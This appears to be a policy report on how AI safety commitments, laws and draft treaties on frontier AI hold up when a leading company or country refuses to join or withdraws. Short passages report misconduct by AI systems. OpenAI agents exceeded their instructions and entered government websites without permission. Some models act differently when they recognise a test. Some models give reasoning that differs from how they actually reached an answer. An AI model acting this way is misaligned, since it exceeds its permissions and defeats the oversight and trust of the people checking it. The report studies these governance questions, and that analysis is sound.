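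The plan would restore some of what the network dropped from its name. It begins with the danger of losing control over AI and includes incident reporting and outside checks, which the network's guidance does not require of developers. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee member Liam Byrne, Prime Minister Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne asked whether companies would accept this, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, but he did not name a company that had agreed to the four principles.

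The British plan is still only a proposal, with no text, signatories, verification rules or withdrawal terms. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. A Greek summary of Politico's reporting, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain can build on Trump's remark about minimum guardrails, and Burnham deliberately used the word "guardrails" too so that everyone would be "talking the same language".

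If the United States refuses, the rest of the G20 could adopt a compact without it, as they did with the Johannesburg declaration. They could still promise to keep humans in control and to use AI for good. The absence of the United States would do much more to weaken the guardrails on reporting and independent checks, because most of the developers that would have to report incidents and admit independent experts are American. Britain could ask those companies to take part voluntarily, as it already does when AISI tests their models, but a company could stop whenever it liked, and the United States government would not have promised to object.

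## Company safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

AI companies can also limit themselves without waiting for governments, and several have published policies on what they will do before they train or release a dangerous model. Each company makes these promises separately, but some now include a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise to take a safety measure only if relevant rivals do the same. If one leading company refuses, the others may be free to drop the measure too, without anyone formally withdrawing from an agreement.

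### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals did.

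Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of its own AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. Its recommendation for the industry is much harder to meet, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. Under that recommendation, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither hackers backed by a leading state nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

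Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. For the third reason, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

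These reasons rest on a collective-action argument. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This argument is stronger for the risk of weapons development than for the risk of losing control of a model. If a rival already sells an unguarded model that can help design a weapon, a second, well-guarded model adds little danger. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape the company's control.

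### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise to pause just before it became hard to keep. The company's account partly supports them. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In that situation, Anthropic would pause and careless rivals would not, which is when an unconditional promise to pause is most valuable.

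Anthropic probably did not violate the wording of its policy. The company had always reserved the right to revise it, and the earlier version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. But the summary at the front of that version included the promise without this exception, so readers had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it was.

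*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not follow. The group also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic would have helped create the careless competition it feared.

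### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the company's commitments that depend on what competitors do. The policy took effect in July and was still the current version on Anthropic's policy page (2026) in early December. The two commitments that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

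One commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead were three months and the safety work needed five, the commitment would cover only the first three months.

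The other commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed how much those competitors reduce risk overall, and delay until it can. The commitment stops applying if even one of them cannot make a strong safety argument.

A third commitment applies if a rival adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also afford. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

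Neither commitment to delay covers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has several close competitors and only some of them are careful. The policy then requires no delay, although Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider" one anyway. This question is no longer remote, because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based that judgement on future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met it. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close behind.

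The threshold has also moved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under Version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July. The board must approve each change, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so rivals have no notice period in which to respond.

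Some of Anthropic's duties do not depend on what rivals do. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust that helps choose directors must both approve the report. The company must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic would therefore still have to report even if a rival's refusal removed its duty to delay.

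### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model might reach the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

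The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It says the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too, but it sets no test for deciding this.

Secrecy about a rival's safeguards tends to preserve OpenAI's commitment and suspend Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has behaved recklessly, whereas Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors begins only when it has strong evidence that they are careful. If OpenAI does relax its safeguards, they must stay stronger than the rival's, but that is a low standard if the rival has almost none. The main limit on how far OpenAI can relax them is then its own judgement about overall risk, which no outsider has to agree with.

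### How one departure can empty a pact

Suppose five labs agree to delay any model that fails a safety test. Labs A to E hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the industry's computing capacity. Lab A has set no condition for staying. Lab B will stay only while the members' combined share, including its own, is at least 70%. The equivalent thresholds for C, D and E are 55%, 30% and 20%. With all five labs in the agreement, the share is 100% and all four conditions are met.

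| Lab that leaves | Share it requires | Members' share before it leaves | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 100% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| D | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| E | 20% | 8% | 0% |

Lab A's departure leaves 60%, which is enough for C, D and E but not for B, which requires 70%. B's exit then takes the share below the 55% that C requires, and the rest follow. The order in which the labs leave doesn't matter, because no group without A can reach B's 70%, no group without A and B can reach C's 55%, and so on down to E.

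If B had required 60% instead of 70%, all four labs would have stayed, and the pact would have kept 60% of the industry instead of none. If B insisted on 70%, negotiators could still limit the damage by getting C to accept 35%. C, D and E would then remain after B left, with 35% of the industry between them.

Restarting the pact after a collapse would be harder than preserving it. Even with B's condition at 60%, all four would have to return together, because anyone rejoining first would find participation far below the share it required. This is a good reason to give the others time to talk before any exit takes effect, so that B can reconsider while the pact still exists.

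Real companies do not publish conditions this precise, and they may exaggerate their conditions to pressure the largest lab. Computing capacity is also a poor measure of danger, because a lab with 8% of it could still release a dangerous model. The example still shows why Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is fragile, because the promise resembles a requirement of 100% participation among the companies close to building a highly capable model.

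### OpenAI's shared limits and its own pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult.

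Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more formal proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to adopt common limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

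OpenAI says that pausing training of its most advanced models came "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious labs need shared rules so that they are not left behind. It paused the training in September after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission, and said it would resume only once it had additional safeguards. Days later it delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports both decisions in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

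The pause partly undermines that argument, since OpenAI, a leading lab, stopped without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and embarrassing incidents had just given it other reasons to act. Its short pause is therefore weaker evidence than a long one that began before any accident and continued while a competitor moved ahead.

### Anthropic's reply on measurement

OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure for the limits. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. More capable models usually have lower perplexity.

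Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same, and it would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

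Labs could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text containing that letter very badly, so its perplexity would understate its abilities. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check. To rely on each other's scores, labs would first need a common test text and somebody independent to run the test.

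### Amodei's case for legislation

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's statement, outlined a law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, a limit on how quickly AI may improve its successors, and capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching safety measures. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as public releases, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

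Anthropic has begun some safety measures alone. It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait fourteen days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a wait Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same, though the company calls its own measures experiments and could extend or drop them.

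Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A law would partly address that objection by giving a government the final decision, but a leading company could still shape the rules to suit itself.

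### If one leading lab refused

OpenAI's shared limits would be the first to fail. A lab could adopt a limit alone, as OpenAI's chief scientist suggested when he proposed the idea, but OpenAI argues that cautious labs need common rules to avoid falling behind. A lab that refused the limits would gain from the others' restraint. The others might keep to them for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in September, but probably not for a year. An agreement among rivals to hold back products may also break competition law, which gives a reluctant company a respectable excuse not to sign.

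Anthropic's fourteen-day wait and six-week delay would survive the largest member's withdrawal because they never depended on other companies. Both are short enough for one company to accept alone, which also limits how much they can achieve. Publishing loss figures would remain partly useful, since each lab's own trend is informative even if another lab keeps its figures secret.

Of these proposals, only a law like Amodei's could bind the lab that refused, but it would not bind companies outside the legislature's jurisdiction. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait would use up less than half of a six-month lead, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The law would also have to pass, and in November President Trump promised not to allow strong regulation of AI.

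### What still binds a lab that leaves

Some laws already apply to a company whether or not it belongs to a voluntary pact. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such revenue thresholds spare them the burden. A small lab with a dangerous model may also escape the main duties because its revenue is below the threshold.

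If a lab left a pact, the California and New York laws would do more to keep it disclosing information than to keep it restrained. California requires a company to follow its own safety framework but mostly lets the company decide what the framework says. The lab could delete a promised delay from its framework, publish the new version with its reasons within thirty days, and still comply. If the framework already made the delay depend on what rivals do, the state could enforce the delay only when that condition was met. A leading lab could also easily afford the maximum fines, which are $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Congress could override both laws.

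The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but a company that leaves the code must still meet the Act's requirements in another way. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and is still bound by the Act. The main way to avoid the Act is to keep a model off the European market, which would be expensive for a lab that depends on sales but easy for one that uses its best model only internally.

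A contract can bind a company for longer than its own policy does. A lab could hire outside evaluators for two years and give up the right to dismiss them early, so that leaving a pact would not end their access. This would work like WTO arbitration agreements, which stay in force after a government leaves the wider arrangement. Companies that sell shares to the public must also give investors accurate information. Anthropic reported its threshold decision in a stock market filing, where a misleading statement could lead to lawsuits. Neither obligation would make a lab pause unless the contract required it, but both make it harder to change course quietly.

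Six companies have also agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their March 2025 agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum published a summary of the agreement but not the contract, so the public does not know what obligations a member would still have after leaving. Confidentiality duties commonly outlast contracts of this kind, but they would not require a former member to send new warnings. The other labs would then have to rely on incident reports required by law, which go to governments and may reach competitors late or not at all.

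## Withdrawal terms in draft treaties on advanced AI

A treaty could bind a lab that refused to join a pact between companies, but no government has yet signed one that limits frontier AI. Researchers have drafted such treaties, but they disagree about how hard it should be for a country to leave. Some of the strictest exit terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. It wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until someone can do so safely.

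### A treaty led by two countries

MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor.

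Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone hiding a cluster that small could not easily train a banned model. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% efficiency, could pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours. A country that withdrew with its large data centres intact could therefore break the limits almost at once.

The two leading countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. The council would set the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that tracked the chips. All these decisions would need consensus.

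### Giving up the chips before leaving

Under Article XV, the treaty has unlimited duration. A member may leave on twelve months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" justify it, the same test as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

During those twelve months, the member must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. To do this, it must either send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to recipients the Council approves, or disable them permanently. MIRI could not readily find a precedent for such a duty.

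The United States would have to give up a large amount of hardware. Five leading developers alone were using the equivalent of about 6.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. At MIRI's price of about $500,000 for sixteen, that is roughly $190 billion of equipment, although newer chips provide the same capacity for less. Article XV does not remove a departing country from the Council during its notice year, so the country could veto every proposed destination for its chips. Destroying them would then be the only way to comply.

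### The threat of force

A country that has left remains subject to Article XII, which lets any member take "protective actions" against a state trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If these fail or there is no time for them, a member may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must use no more force than necessary, explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger has ended. The Council reviews each action.

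A former member might become a target without announcing that it wanted superintelligence, because the draft's definitions presume that aim when AI development exceeds the training limits without authorisation. A country that withdrew and trained another model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore fall under Article XII, although any response would still have to be proportionate.

The legal basis for using force against a state would be weaker after it left the treaty. Members promise not to treat a justified protective action as a provocation, but a former member would no longer be bound by that promise. MIRI bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers reject its use against a danger that is not yet imminent. A treaty among some states cannot override the Charter's limits on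 force.

The threat is also least credible against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the Security Council. A government that bombed American data centres would risk nuclear war to prevent a danger it might not be certain of. MIRI acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

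MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents the treaty's procedures, including the exit process, as a way to avoid war. Governments that feared superintelligence might attack an AI project even without a treaty, so they would be safer if they had already agreed on inspections, dispute settlement and an orderly exit. This is a good reason to have exit terms, but it does not make a nuclear power likely to obey them.

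### If the United States or China left

Neither the article on the Council nor the one on withdrawal provides for the loss of a leading state. Read literally, they would leave the Council with one member, which could amend the treaty and order inspections without anyone else's consent. If the United States left, Britain and Japan would belong to a treaty that China controlled. They would probably leave too, or demand seats on the Council as a condition of staying.

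If the United States or China withdrew, no member could lawfully start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, because such runs need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The remaining power would have to change that rule. It would also have to pay the whole regular budget, since only Council members contribute to it.

The departing country would keep a great deal of information. The technical body must give both leading states everything it receives, unfiltered, including the register of every member's large chip clusters. Article XV has no survival clause to keep this material confidential after a country withdraws.

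A Chinese exit would probably do less damage than an American one. In a separate essay on countries outside the treaty, MIRI argues that a coalition can cope with outsiders if it controls the supply of chips. That supply depends on American designers, Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. A country cut off from it would gradually fall behind as its chips aged.

If China left and kept all its hardware, it would have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and would struggle to buy more. It is building its own chip industry, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. If the United States left, it would have about 70% of the computing power, most of the chip designers and strong influence over Taiwan and the Netherlands. The coalition could then have more trouble getting chips than the United States would.

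The remaining power might also stop obeying the limits. MIRI expects that countries with their own hardware may join a race if they are not certain they can stop someone else's project. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will.

Whether China would hold back depends heavily on whether it trusts the United States to do the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose China values both countries holding back at 10, racing alone at 7, both racing at 3, and holding back alone at 0. If the chance that the United States holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p to China and racing is worth 7p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above one half. An American notice of withdrawal would push p close to zero, so China would probably race even though it would still prefer that neither country did.

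If the United States withdrew, the technical body could still inspect data centres in smaller countries. China might keep admitting inspectors for a while if it hoped to bring the United States back. But the treaty would no longer limit most of the world's AI hardware, and its chip controls would depend on companies that answered to the United States.

### Why Finke recommends four months' notice

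Finke starts from a different danger, that a country outside the treaty might catch up with its members. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute. An outside country that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before that country overtakes them.

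The notice period should therefore be no longer than the time the outsider needs for construction. Finke assumes that a training run at the cap needs roughly as much computing power as a single American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. The record for building such a data centre is about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is shorter than the notice period in most of the international agreements in an earlier sample.

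The table below shows how far ahead the outsider would be when a member became free to respond, assuming the outsider builds in four months and the member already has a data centre ready to use.

| Notice period | If the member gives notice when construction starts | If it gives notice two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Level | 2 months ahead |
| 12 months | 8 months ahead | 10 months ahead |

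These results depend heavily on construction time. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, and a year's notice would be just short enough for such a project. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could see the chips arriving before construction began, they could allow a longer notice period.

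The two proposals protect different countries. MIRI's twelve-month withdrawal period gives the remaining members time to replace the departing country's money and inspectors, prepare sanctions, and watch it dismantle its data centres. Finke's four-month period lets a member respond to a rival outside the agreement, which works only because that member keeps its chips. Under MIRI's terms, the member would be dismantling its data centres while the rival built one. MIRI would instead have the coalition keep chips from the rival or, as a last resort, stop it by force.

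Neither period works well for the other purpose. If the United States left because it wanted to race, Finke's terms would give everyone else four months' warning before the United States could use every chip it owned. A treaty could include both periods, with four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large enough data centre and twelve months' notice otherwise. The inspectors would have to be able to make that finding without the Council's consent, or the other leading power could block it.

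Instead of leaving, members could also respond to a rival by raising the cap together for a limited time, which would keep inspections running. MIRI's draft already lets the head of the technical body change the training limits for thirty days in an emergency, subject to the Council's veto.

Finke's treaty would last only five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. An impatient member might wait for the end date instead of withdrawing, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race.

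Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. That treaty is weak support for the idea because it allowed any party to end it on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended for every party in 1936.

### Starting without the superpowers

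Another proposal begins with middle powers, countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada that have some influence over AI but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. They would form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China, then use trade to press both to accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Neither the United States nor China could block it, because the rest of the world has more than half of global GDP and nearly four-fifths of the population. Nor could either country meet the threshold alone, since the United States has only about 4% of the world's population and China has less than 20% of both. If the threshold were based on computing power instead, the United States could block it or meet it by itself.

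The population test would be harder to meet. The European Union and Japan together have more than a fifth of the world's GDP but only about 7% of its people. Adding India would be enough. Without it, they would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A country that pursued more dangerous AI research outside the inspection system would face heavier penalties, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify the response to each step in advance, and all members would impose it together so that no single country faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. As more countries joined, staying outside would do a country more harm, and each superpower might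 eventually join to put pressure on the other.

This design can survive an American refusal because it does not rely on American participation. If the United States joined and later left, the penalties for non-members would apply to it again. But the threshold is based on people and money, neither of which guarantees influence over AI. A coalition could meet both tests without the Netherlands or South Korea, which has two of the three main makers of the memory used in AI chips, and still have little that an American developer needed.

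The United States could also offer members better trade terms one at a time, or threaten to withdraw their military protection. Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for members that give in, but these might deter countries that already doubt the coalition will last. The proposal also concedes that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. The plan therefore has its best chance early, when fewer governments are likely to see a reason to accept the losses.

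Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and suggests that middle powers help the United States compete with China, using the American need for their help to bargain for better treatment. This approach is less likely to provoke American retaliation, but it would also speed up the race that the coalition is meant to prevent.

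### Chips that need permission from several countries

Withdrawal would be less dangerous if a departing country's chips stopped working. MIRI's draft mentions a licensing system as an option but does not rely on it. Each new chip would contain a lock that opened only with current approval from several countries. If a member left, the others could stop renewing its licences, and its chips would shut down when their existing licences expired. As with snapback in the Iran deal, the penalty would take effect unless governments acted to prevent it.

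The licences would have to be short-lived. In thirty days, the 100,000-chip data centre described earlier could perform about 10^26 operations, a hundred times the banned level of 10^24. To stop it before it reached that level, a licence would have to expire within about seven hours. With such frequent renewals, a day-long fault in the licensing system could shut down data centres in countries that had broken no rules.

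Negotiators would also have to decide how many countries must approve a licence. If every member had to approve, a departing United States could refuse to renew the others' licences and shut down their chips as well. If approval from any three of five countries were enough, the four remaining members could keep their own chips running, while the departing country could do so only if two of them, such as close allies, agreed to help.

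A treaty could not yet depend on locks of this kind. In 2025 MIRI estimated, based on earlier research, that locks a capable government could not secretly defeat would take another two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. Fitting them to existing chips could take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Finke's 2026 proposal still assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips.

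The two-to-five-year estimate also assumes that a government would face serious consequences if others caught it tampering. A country that has openly left the treaty no longer needs to hide its tampering. It has the chips in its own buildings, can study the locks for as long as it likes and can risk ruining some of the chips. It could also use older chips without locks or manufacture new ones. The United States would be especially well placed to do this because its companies design most of the chips. The locks might therefore delay the United States without stopping it.

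MIRI also mentions a simpler arrangement in which the United States and China install switches that can permanently shut off each other's clusters. Each government might fear that the other would use its switch during an unrelated crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, and that fear would give both a reason to act first.

### Data centres in third countries

MIRI's last option is to put important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. This needs no new technology, since companies already run data centres abroad and use them remotely. Unlike a reactor under item-specific safeguards, the hardware would be outside the departing country's territory, so the host could act without that country's permission.

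A host that neither superpower could intimidate would be hard to find. A country that relied on the United States for its defence might not seize American chips if the United States withdrew. The owner could also copy its trained models home before giving notice of withdrawal. Neither government is likely to accept the arrangement while it sees AI as essential to its own security.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

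*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building a government's commitments into its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent would normally obey its government but refuse any action that would breach a specified treaty, such as organising a training run above the treaty's limit. Before acting, it would find the relevant provisions, consider what they might mean and, if necessary, check a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk was too high.

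Governments might accept the use of treaty-following AI agents more readily than intrusive inspections, because each could gain some assurance about the other's agents without seeing everything they did. Inspectors would still have to check that both governments were using the treaty-following versions. The proposal also focuses on agents that governments use, so it might not cover a private lab's agents.

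The approach is still a research proposal, although AI systems can already do some of the legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition for students. The arguments received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation and clarity. Models have improved greatly since then, so legal skill may not remain the main obstacle.

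It is harder to know whether an agent follows the reasoning it gives. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but used a different method to reach their answers. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent could therefore pass an inspection and still break the treaty later.

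A treaty-following agent could be useful during a notice period, because it would keep refusing prohibited tasks until its government's exit took effect. After that, the government would have no treaty obligations for the agent to follow. It could retrain the agent, replace it with another model or give the work to people. The proposal suggests that such agents might make some promises almost irrevocable, including promises to share the benefits of AI. That seems too optimistic if the government that made the promise also controls the model.

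### How hard leaving should be

Penalties can make restraint easier. In the earlier example, China would hold back only if it thought the chance of American restraint was above one half. A penalty that reduced the value of racing by 1, whether or not the United States raced too, would lower that threshold to one third. But if the penalty depends on American chip controls, American withdrawal removes it and raises the threshold back to one half, just when trust has collapsed.

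Harsh exit terms may also keep countries from joining. Governments' views of AI are likely to change quickly, and Finke argues that they will prefer a treaty with a plausible way out. MIRI can reply that a country outside its coalition would have no access to advanced chips and would face protective actions anyway, so joining would restrict it only a little more. This argument is strong for a country that has to import its chips but much weaker for the United States, because the coalition could not easily deny it chips unless the United States had already joined.

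A member that changed its mind about the treaty could avoid the exit terms by never giving notice. Under MIRI's draft, it could keep the chips it would have to surrender if it announced its withdrawal. It could also use its seat on the Council to veto inspections of its own sites and block the appointment of a head of the technical body, much as the United States blocked appointments at the World Trade Organization. MIRI could reduce this temptation by removing a government's vote on inspections of its own territory.

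Easy exit has the opposite weakness, because if a country can leave in four months with all its data centres, the others may keep secret projects ready in case it does. The limits could still be worth having, since they would slow dangerous training while they lasted and a formal notice would give some warning. But they would provide little protection against a leading state that had decided to race.

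One compromise would be to tighten the exit terms as the treaty became more ambitious. MIRI imagines the United States and China starting with warnings and limited disclosures, then telling each other about large training runs, and only later accepting verified limits. A few months' notice would be enough for the early stages, since a country that left would take little with it except information. The duty to give up chips could begin when the limits did, after each government had some experience of whether the other kept its word.

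## What the cases have in common and where they differ

An agreement can outlast the departure of its largest member, but what it can still do varies widely. The table compares eight cases in which a leading power left an agreement, declined to join it or obstructed it from within. It omits North Korea because it was never the largest member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the AI companies because they have no shared pact with binding limits that one of them could leave.

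| Agreement | What the largest member did | Verification | Information sharing | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | United States withdrew twice | Reviews continue for the others, short of money | Others still report; a university estimates American emissions | No other country has left; effect on targets unknown |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | United States withdrew its signature | Had not started | Had not started | Eleven countries kept most of the rules |
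| WTO appeals | United States stayed and blocked appointments | Losers can stop rulings from binding, except under the substitute | Continues | Most members want appeals back, but some exploit the gap |
| Iran nuclear deal | United States withdrew | Largely intact for almost three years, then shrank | Continued, with growing gaps | Iran kept to the main limits for just over a year |
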